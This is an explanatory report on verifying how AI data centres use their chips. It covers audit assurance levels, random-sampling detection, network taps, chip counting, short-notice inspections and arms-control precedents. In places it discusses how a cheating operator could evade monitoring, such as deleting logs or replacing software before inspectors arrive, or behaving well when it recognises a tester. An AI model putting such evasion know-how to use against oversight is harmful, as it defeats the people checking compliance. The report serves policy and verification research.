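# Short-notice inspections and tamper-resistant monitoring of AI data centres: what verification would need and whether it is feasible

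## What the highest level of assurance asks for

Verifying AI data centres means checking whether the companies and states that run large collections of AI chips follow rules about how they use them. The rules may come from a treaty between rival states, or from a regulator that wants a strict audit of one company. Researchers call the two parties the verifier, which checks compliance, and the prover, which runs the data centre and must show that it complies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) took both terms from computer security. The strictest proposals assume that the prover would cheat if it could. They rely on short-notice inspections and on monitoring equipment that must keep working in a building whose owner may want it to fail.

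The basic difficulty is that an observer cannot tell what an AI chip is computing from its heat, fan noise or power draw. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, considers power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and report their readings remotely. Such devices could confirm that the readings are genuine, but not what computation produced them. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, it is also very hard to classify workloads reliably from the hardware's usage records, even when nobody is hiding anything. They add that spying and hacking can uncover a lot about a rival state's data centres but probably cannot give steady access to the details of every computation in them.

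Testing the company's public products doesn't solve this problem. Baker and colleagues point out that a public chatbot gives no sign of systems the company runs only for itself, and that a dishonest company might recognise the tester and behave well during the test. They add that some rules concern how a model was made, which its answers may not reveal.

### Chips, networks and models

An AI chip is a processor built to do a great many multiplications at once. Operators mount several in a server, stack servers in a cabinet called a rack, and wire racks together into a cluster, which can work as one machine. The data centre is the building, and it may house more than one cluster. Baker and colleagues call a cluster large-scale when it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, and call a use of compute large-scale when it would occupy thousands of such chips for several months.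 (Compute means either the amount of calculation, counted in operations, or the chips that perform it.)

The network inside the cluster, which engineers call east-west, carries the partial results that chips working on the same model need from one another. The north-south network connects the data centre to the outside world, carrying customers' requests in and answers out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a monitoring device for the north-south links of sites with around 100,000 AI chips or more, where a single typical link carries millions of packets of data a second. They state that a device on these links makes it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the data centre but does not directly stop the computation.

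The chips run a model, which consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the chips process data, measure how far the model's output is from what the trainers want, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs without changing the weights. A file of weights is small enough to copy and carry, and anyone who steals one can run the model without the safeguards its developer put around it. Chips, by contrast, are bulky, countable and hard to make, so most proposals try to account for compute and infer the rest from it.

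### Four levels of assurance

The best-known scale for how far an audit can be trusted comes from work on auditing AI companies. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The same month, he and more than forty co-authors published a long proposal for such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Audits at each level differ in length and depth of access, but the most useful way to compare the levels is by what the auditor still has to take on trust.

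| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system in several versions; some internal documents | The company's own statements, largely at face value | Achievable now; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems; records of compute allocation; staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026, with work on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
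| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with significant investment soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification of systems, hardware and organisation | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or an unknown break in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with significant investment soon |

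The conclusions an auditor can sign change with the assurance level. At AAL-1, a typical finding would be that three weeks of testing one system produced no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-3, the auditor could use compute accounting, a systematic record of what all the computing power did, to confirm that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

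The important difference here is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may catch mistakes and sloppiness but are much less likely to catch fraud, while AAL-3 should catch most concealment. But rival governments are very sceptical parties who believe the company would exploit any opening, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such a party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

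### What AAL-4 adds

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. The paper proposing it describes it as bridging the literature on auditing and arms control, and says it should give "treaty-grade" confidence. Its intended uses include checking cooperation between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards, though the paper suggests that domestic regulation might also need it if AI becomes dangerous enough.

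Most of the additions can be understood as addressing something that an AAL-3 auditor takes on trust, such as whether the monitoring works. At AAL-4, logging covers the whole infrastructure and is tamper-evident, so later changes to a record can be detected. This is usually done with a commitment, a short code computed from the data that doesn't reveal the data but will no longer match if the data is changed. The software that produces these records is open-source and formally verified, meaning its designers have proved mathematically that it does what its specification requires. A separate team tries to defeat the verification system.

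AAL-3 also cannot detect a compromised hardware supply chain. AAL-4 therefore calls for hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, its settings or the software it runs, and for destructive testing of sample hardware. Destruction is hard to avoid because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can feasibly verify the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might do so would ruin it. Inspectors would therefore have to take apart a sample of chips and infer the condition of the rest from what they find.

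Brundage and colleagues want several audit teams, each independently selected, with full access to the organisation and no shared dependencies, so that one corrupt or incompetent team cannot compromise the result. Inspectors would visit facilities at short notice, make regular unannounced inspections and interview staff. Bounties would reward whistleblowers who disclose theft or compute that the company has not accounted for. Government involvement is probably necessary for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

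With all this in place, the auditor's example conclusion is quite different from the one at AAL-1. The auditor concludes that attestation and cryptographic logs confirm that the company has kept to agreed restrictions on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. AAL-4 should detect relatively small hidden training runs and inference jobs, copies of systems with the safeguards removed, and selective disclosure. It would still miss completely new evasion techniques that well-resourced designers had not thought of, and unknown weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that have long been used and studied.

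None of this exists as a working system. Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-4 infeasible today. They give late 2027 as a possible date if significant investment begins soon after January 2026, and loosely estimate running costs at several million dollars a year. Each month without that investment presumably pushes the date back. The date is not necessarily a consensus among the paper's many authors, since the paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. There is less doubt about the present, since Harack and colleagues also class rules on data-centre computation as not verifiable if states introduced them today.

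Brundage and colleagues trace the infeasibility to three unsolved problems. The first is completeness. An auditor has to know that nothing material is missing from the evidence, and some material events are tiny, such as someone switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of the building on a memory stick. Second, monitoring must be continuous, because a finding can go out of date almost as soon as the auditor has signed it. Third, the information that would convince the verifier is often what the prover most needs to keep secret.

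### The claims a verifier may want to check

How demanding all this is depends on what exactly the prover is claiming. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three things that help in verifying a halt or a limit on AI development: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the AIs trained on them can do. In practice a verifier would probably want to test some of these claims:

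- The site runs only inference. Its chips operate finished models and train none.
- The site serves only approved models, for example ones that have passed an agreed safety test.
- Training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations or a pause for testing at set intervals.
- There is no undeclared compute. This covers AI chips that the verifier has not heard of as well as secret work on chips that it has.

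Baker and colleagues give the logic that connects them. The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it used them for, through technology that protects its secrets. The verifier then has four jobs: to establish that the declared work really happened as declared, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no undeclared large clusters exist. If all four hold, it follows that no large-scale violation took place. (Small violations under several heads could add up to a large one, for which the authors suggest setting each threshold lower, perhaps at half.)

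If an operator claims that a site runs only inference, the verifier can confirm that the declared inference happened without knowing what the site did in the hours between. Verifying the claim therefore depends on the third job as much as on the first. The same is true of a limit on training, which means little if the operator can carry out a second run unseen.

The third and fourth jobs are the hard ones because they require showing that something is absent. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues observe that proving the lack of one takes far more evidence, and that nobody can easily show that no team anywhere is doing a certain kind of work. The task is less hopeless because compute is finite. If a site has 10,000 chips and the verifier can account for 97% of their working time, the work hidden there cannot exceed that of 300 chips, and accounting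 for more of the time lowers that limit. The limit does not cover chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

A prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Even excellent monitoring of known sites adds little if hidden sites are easy to run, and the same holds for detecting hidden sites if known ones are poorly monitored.

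The proposals also differ in the scale of activity they aim to detect. Baker and colleagues' scheme is meant to detect work that uses thousands of chips for months, and it mostly leaves smaller activity alone, partly to limit intrusion. AAL-4 is supposed to catch even relatively small hidden runs, which is much harder.

### Covert adversaries and random checks

No verifier could examine everything a large data centre does, and whether it needs to depends on the kind of opponent it faces. Cryptographers traditionally designed protocols either for parties who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or for malicious parties who will do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced a type in between, the covert adversary, which may break the rules in any way but will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected. Harack and colleagues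 apply this model to states, which they imagine trying to demonstrate compliance while looking for ways around it.

Against such an opponent, the verifier needs to make detection likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile on average. Suppose the prover gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if exposed, and the chance of detection is d. Cheating is then worthwhile on average only if (1 − d) × G is greater than d × L, so the verifier needs d to be at least G / (G + L). This threshold is 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, but 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. The second case is the worrying one for AI, because a government that expects a decisive advantage from one secret training run may accept a high risk of exposure. The model also fails for a prover that is ready to leave the agreement openly, since inspectors would notice but detection alone would not stop it.

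Random checks can produce a useful value of d from surprisingly little checking. Divide the prover's work into many pieces, and let the verifier pick each piece for checking with probability f, independently of the others. A single piece that breaks the rules escapes with probability 1 − f. If there are k such pieces, all of them escape with probability (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

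1 − (1 − f)^k

and one is all it takes to expose a covert adversary. With f at 0.1%, so that the verifier looks at one piece in a thousand, the numbers come out as follows.

| Violations (k) | Chance of catching at least one, f = 0.1% | Chance of catching at least one, f = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly 3/f violations. As the table shows, sampling works against violations that must be repeated thousands of times, such as serving an unapproved model to many users. It is close to useless against a single decisive act, such as the memory stick case.

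Cankaya and colleagues also apply the formula with the roles exchanged, so that k is the number of records the verifier challenges and f is replaced by p, the fraction of all records that are false. With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of exposing a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, so a site that produces a billion records a day needs no more than one that produces a million. This is the main reason people think checking at this scale might be practical.

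The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the sample is random and the prover cannot predict or influence it. If the prover can tell in advance which pieces of work won't be checked, it can put its violations there, and d falls to zero. The second is that the verifier knows about all the prover's chips, because work on chips it doesn't know about is never in the sample.

The other assumption is that the verifier recognises every violation in the sample. If it recognises only half of them, f is in effect halved, and the 95% in the table drops to 78%. No sample is large enough to reveal types of violation that the check cannot recognise at all. The check can also fail honest records by accident. If this happens once in a thousand times, the formula gives the same result for an honest prover as for one that misreports one record in a thousand, and a verifier that makes 3,200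 challenges will very probably accuse the honest prover of a violation.

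## Three views on whether it is feasible

Hardly anyone who writes about AI verification thinks states could verify compliance with detailed rules on data-centre computation today. They disagree about what states could check soon, and whether rivals could base an agreement on those checks. Some researchers and engineers think governments could add monitoring equipment to existing data centres within a few years. Others would start with steps that need no new technology: counting chips, gathering them at known sites, inspecting the sites and switching off whatever inspectors can't check. Sceptics doubt that better equipment alone would solve the problem, because checks strict enough to satisfy one side may reveal more than the other side will accept.

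Some people belong to more than one camp. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the main proposals for starting with inspections and also the report by Harack and colleagues, which is the fullest case for adding equipment. Several of the sceptics want verification to succeed.

### Adding equipment to existing data centres

Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computation within a few years if they made a serious effort. In their summary table, they rate such rules "yes" after five years of serious work, but rules on AI-enabled weapons only "limited".

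They tried to make this conclusion hold under bad conditions. They assume that developers can train large models across many distant sites with hardly any loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

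Their scheme combines monitored hardware with a neutral data centre, which the parties build and guard together so that neither can read what the other brings in. It would work roughly like this:

1. Both parties inspect the hardware in the prover's data centre. Continuous monitoring then guards against later changes.
2. While the chips work, trusted hardware computes commitments to the data involved, including the code and the model's weights. The verifier receives only the commitments.
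3. The prover brings the data to the neutral data centre, where computers calculate the commitments afresh. If they match, this is the same data that the chips used.
4. The verifier's tests run on the data inside the neutral data centre. The tests can stay secret too, and the parties learn only the results.

There are two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that hides data even from the machine's operator and lets the chip attest to the software it runs. The other places verified devices in the network to compute commitments to all traffic passing through them. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could use both at once, so that a flaw in the chips' security features would not also disable the network devices.

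Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about equipment outside the chips than about new features inside them. A new on-chip feature might need the cooperation of firms such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI compute. External devices can use older manufacturing methods, so rival states could make them together or test them afterwards. They think that designing, building and deploying such devices might take as little as several months of focused work. That estimate doesn't cover the whole scheme, and they leave open how difficult, expensive and slow it would be to install the network version at scale. They expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable unless governments decide to act.

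Baker and colleagues put less weight on any single design. They describe six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
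| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters measure total use, and trusted chips check that the declared work is accurate and adds up to that total | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
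| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

A complete version of any one layer could, in principle, cover all four of the verifier's jobs, from confirming declared work to finding hidden clusters. The layers back each other up because they mostly fail for different reasons. A backdoor in a chip does not affect a tap outside it. Someone who falsified the tap's records would still have to make them agree with the power readings, and would probably need help from staff who might reveal it. If each of three layers had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it one time in eight.

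However, the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. Taps and sensors both rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data, and a small group of loyal accomplices could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Baker and colleagues themselves call the layers only "largely independent".

They also give no date. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they could outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they had identified. But they expect that a determined state could probably get around the hardware layers until research and development progresses substantially, though the layers based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

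Plan A has a more definite timetable. It is the strategy in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) until 2040. The United States and China would first trace the world's AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, and let each other's auditors inspect them. The monitoring technology for the whitesites would take one to two years to prepare. The article's writer has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, so this estimate is not disinterested.

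The day after *Plan A* was released, Larsen (2026) wrote that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain. The scenario depends on the two governments eventually agreeing on whether anyone could still steal model weights. If the governments were not confident in their precautions, AI development would stay paused.

Two of the authors, Dean and Larsen, have since examined a lighter scheme in which companies publish how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) concluded that the basic version was not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

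Engineers have started to build parts of the equipment. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, is working on a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its paper, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives no completion date. The firm expects governments to use such tools alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Progress seems to be slow. *Fides*, which presents an open-source prototype of one monitoring device, reports that Amodo graded 17 strands of engineering work that its approach needs and found only four active. (The reported grades add up to 18, so the details are doubtful.) Mass production of secure taps is also an open question. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calls for a comparison of how fast factories could produce them with realistic deployment dates.

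Supporters of this approach would find a delay of a few years much easier to explain away than a realistic trial in which attackers repeatedly fooled all the equipment at once. Such evidence may come fairly soon. Lucid Computing, a start-up in the same field, runs a test site with Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods and publishes the results, including negative ones. If the methods withstand these attacks, that would be weaker evidence than if they fail, because a few racks in a research cluster are very different from a site with 100,000 chips controlled by a hostile government.

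### Counting, inspecting and switching off

The alternative is to begin with work that inspectors could do now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance if both were committed to an agreement. It finds that the vast majority of methods need years of research and development, with physical inspection the main exception. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that declared chips don't leave.

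Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can often substitute for technology. If a government lets inspectors walk through its data centres, there is less need for chips that can securely report their own location. They therefore think verification of many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, if there is a great deal of political will and the monitored countries participate to some extent.

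They would track AI chips rather than search for secret data centres, because covert buildings may be hard to detect and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The supply chain for these chips is narrow, so a verifier can register them at the factory or in a declared data centre and monitor them from then on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise lists the amount and location of compute among the properties states could verify now or in the near future.

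Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can exclude sites that could not support a large training run. At the remaining sites, the prover has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours are left for a violation. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about this step, because repeating some of the declared work requires a computing facility that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Excluding small sites is also risky, since several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. They see more promise in limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, which requires physical access but no access to code.

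If chips are switched off, inspectors don't need to work out what they are computing, and a power meter can show that they are doing no work. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The monitoring tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. Shutting them down is expensive, because a closed data centre can't serve its customers either. Inspectors would also have to keep checking that it stays closed.

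*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty along these lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold back the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely, which might take decades. The draft sets two thresholds for training compute, measured in operations.

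| Size of training run (operations) | Rule | Time needed on 1,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | Less than 7 hours |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it | 7 hours to 29 days |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than 29 days |

The times in the last column are rough and assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of an Nvidia H100. At that rate, 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. One hundred chips would take less than ten months. Inspectors enforcing the draft treaty would therefore have to account for much smaller clusters than Baker and colleagues had in mind.

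The prohibition would also cover models much like those already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms and data keep increasing what developers can achieve at a given scale.

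Under the draft, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find the chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. They could also use challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a particular site. Governments would gather the chips in monitored facilities and track new ones as they leave the factory. Monitors would start by determining whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The draft would also ban some AI research, which verifiers would look for through interviews and whistleblowers. The United States and China would each be able to verify compliance independently.

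Scher and colleagues believe that this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. They concede that the political will does not exist, and they propose building up to the agreement in stages. They also acknowledge that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, forgo useful AI capabilities and risk leaking sensitive information. They think these drawbacks are justified because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. A government less worried about superintelligence may not agree.

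The draft still needs some new equipment. If the chips in monitored facilities are to keep running, somebody has to verify what they do, and Scher and colleagues cite both Baker and Harack for this. MIRI also hosts *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design that uses network taps by default and checks a random sample of the records. Plan A begins by tracing and relocating chips. The two camps therefore disagree more about what to do until the tools are ready than about the tools themselves.

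Counting chips is only useful if dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Scher and Thiergart name better algorithms and distributed training as core difficulties. Proof that a small or scattered collection of chips was enough to advance the most capable systems would do the most to undermine this approach. The effect of limiting compute is also uncertain. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 3.5 and 8. If the slowdown were much smaller, limits based on even a perfect count of the world's chips would cause little delay.

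### Doubts that an agreement could rest on verification

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have been valuable, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley (2026) tells this story in *Proving the Negative* because both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than figures from technical experts.

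Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, then considers a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of those runs. He draws three warnings about it from arms-control scholarship.

Information that shows compliance is hard to separate from information worth stealing. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips were used, how they were connected, what their network traffic was and what work they did. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its military. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this dilemma helps explain why arms control is so rare.

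Better analysis increases the risk that monitoring data will reveal sensitive information. A series of summary reports may look harmless but reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to someone who combines it with satellite images and records of hiring and purchases. The prover also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data the verifier stores today.

Daley's last warning, drawn from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that instruments alone cannot determine what counts as adequate verification. In the test-ban debate, opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents made the assumptions that favoured the evader and treated any remaining possibility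 of evasion as disqualifying. Daley expects the same to happen with AI.

His main argument is that these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads the prover to restrict data, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and so increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

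Harack and colleagues designed their scheme to interrupt this cycle near the start. If neither party can read the other's data in the neutral data centre, they should have less to fear from sharing it. Daley calls the property they need filterability, meaning that the compliance claim can be separated from everything else and the prover can check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that anyone can do the same for a large data centre against a hostile state.

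The argument assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. If a lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have no reason to join, and monitoring technology could not change that. Daley does not rule out a workable agreement. He recommends joint testing before negotiating positions become fixed. He also wants training runs to be detected while they are under way, because by the time a verifier learns of a finished run, the prover may already have copied the model.

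*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) raises more detailed doubts about the technology. It rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement.

| Grade | Meaning | Entries | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | 8 | Physical inspection, export controls, coarse power monitoring |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | 7 | Chip registries, location tracking by software |
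| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | No clear route to building it | 3 | Training runs that start only when several parties give cryptographic approval |

There are 26 entries because six mechanisms appear at two grades. Remote attestation, for instance, is near-term if it builds on existing commercial chips but requires R&D if it has to resist a state.

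Most of the easy mechanisms are poorly suited to a treaty. Ansari names six that would form the core of treaty verification, and four of them still require R&D. Physical inspection is the only one of the six that states could deploy now, which lends some support to starting there.

Ansari also worries about timing. States can insist on new features in AI chips only while a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced ones, and Ansari estimates that this window could close between 2032 and 2036. New on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari published the ratings, the mechanisms would come into widespread use between late 2031 and spring 2034.

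This is a serious problem for plans that depend on new chips, but a smaller one for Harack and colleagues, who prefer external devices for this reason. The quickest version of their scheme uses network taps, which Ansari does not rate separately, so the ratings do not directly test it. The ratings are also based on one researcher's reading of published work, without a formal survey of experts. Ansari concludes that hardware-level governance is feasible in principle, though some parts are more mature than others.

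The sovereignty objections are partly independent of engineering. If some authority could disable chips remotely, the few states that produce chips would gain leverage over everyone else, and Ansari expects importing states to resist. The objection is much weaker against a tap that only records traffic. Ansari also cites a more radical critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, which lends this view some support. Ansari notes that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced systems.

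Friedman criticises Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that monitoring can help show whether a state broke a rule but cannot give it a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and that each would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

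The history of arms control offers some support to both sides. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight. States evidently do sign agreements that they cannot verify, though the article describes these as fragile. A separate article, AMC Insights (2026), concludes that rules based on AI capabilities would be most feasible with less intrusive verification. Such verification would be much less intrusive than the continuous monitoring that AAL-4 requires.

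Ankit Panda, who writes about nuclear weapons, draws a more hopeful lesson in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). Panda advises against planning for the worst case and recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't answer Daley's point that governments tend to assume the worst when deciding how much access to allow.

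A successful joint trial would weaken the sceptics' case most. American and Chinese specialists would have to agree beforehand on what the equipment should detect and how much it may reveal, and both would have to accept the results. If the equipment then detected the violations planned for the trial and leaks stayed within the agreed limit, Daley's cycle would no longer look inevitable. Without such a trial, his argument rests mainly on an analogy with nuclear and biological weapons, which he says is one of method, not strategy.

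### Where the views part

The camps give different answers, or attach different odds, to these questions of fact:

- Can inspectors who arrive at short notice establish how many chips a site holds and what they are doing before the operator can change anything?
- Can monitoring equipment keep giving true readings for years inside a building that a hostile state controls?
- Can recorded data and repeated calculations account for nearly all the work that a large cluster did?
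- Can a verifier rule out training at a site without reading the developer's code?
- Can a prover invent a false account of a training run that passes every check?
- How many chips could a state hide, and how far could it advance AI with them?
- How soon could factories produce enough equipment for the world's large data centres?
- Can monitoring confirm compliance without revealing more than companies and governments are willing to disclose?

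## What short-notice inspections can establish

Physical inspection is the only core method of treaty verification that states could use now. Ansari says that inspections take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. An inspection shows only the state of the site during the visit, so its value depends on what the operator can change before the inspectors get in and after they leave.

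### Declaration and notice

Inspectors need something to check the site against. In nuclear safeguards, a facility gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of its nuclear material, which the agency's inspectors compare with what they find. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a similar confidential inventory for data centres, covering chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. Two governments that inspect each other could perhaps exchange lists directly, as the United States and Russia did for missiles.

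The verifier then announces the visit. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives the agency's inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear activities, allows the agency to shorten the usual notice in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) gives the notice period as two hours when inspectors ask to see another part of a site alongside a routine inspection or a check of the building's design.

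The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the timetable. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, had a more elaborate timetable, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

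| Type of inspection | Minimum notice | When the host learns which site | Limits on delay and removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours in most cases, 2 hours for some places on a site under inspection | With the notice | Short notice is the main protection |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team enters the country | With the notice | Host starts recording vehicles that leave within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and gives access within 108 hours |
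| INF Treaty, short-notice inspection | 16 hours before the team enters the country | 4 to 24 hours after the team lands | Host stops removing missiles and related equipment within an hour of the time set for naming the site, and gets the team there within 9 hours |

Under the INF timetable, the host knew at least 20 hours ahead that inspectors would visit some site, but it might learn which one only about an hour before it had to stop removing missiles. The chemical weapons rules are much slower. A host that uses every permitted delay can keep inspectors out for five days after a 12-hour notice, although at most declared facilities the limits add up to 39 hours.

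At a data centre, a freeze on movements would probably help inspectors more than shortening the notice period by a few hours. Moving thousands of AI chips takes vehicles and people, so an operator could move few of them in an hour. But an hour is plenty of time to stop a job, delete logs or replace software.

Hosts also have legitimate uses for the notice period. When the IAEA asks to visit a location in the United States, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, notifies the owner in writing. Staff then identify any export-controlled technology or national security information on the site, sometimes with help from a government advance team. A data centre operator given no notice would have to do this while the inspectors waited, and would probably refuse access to more of the building as a result.

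### Inside the data centre

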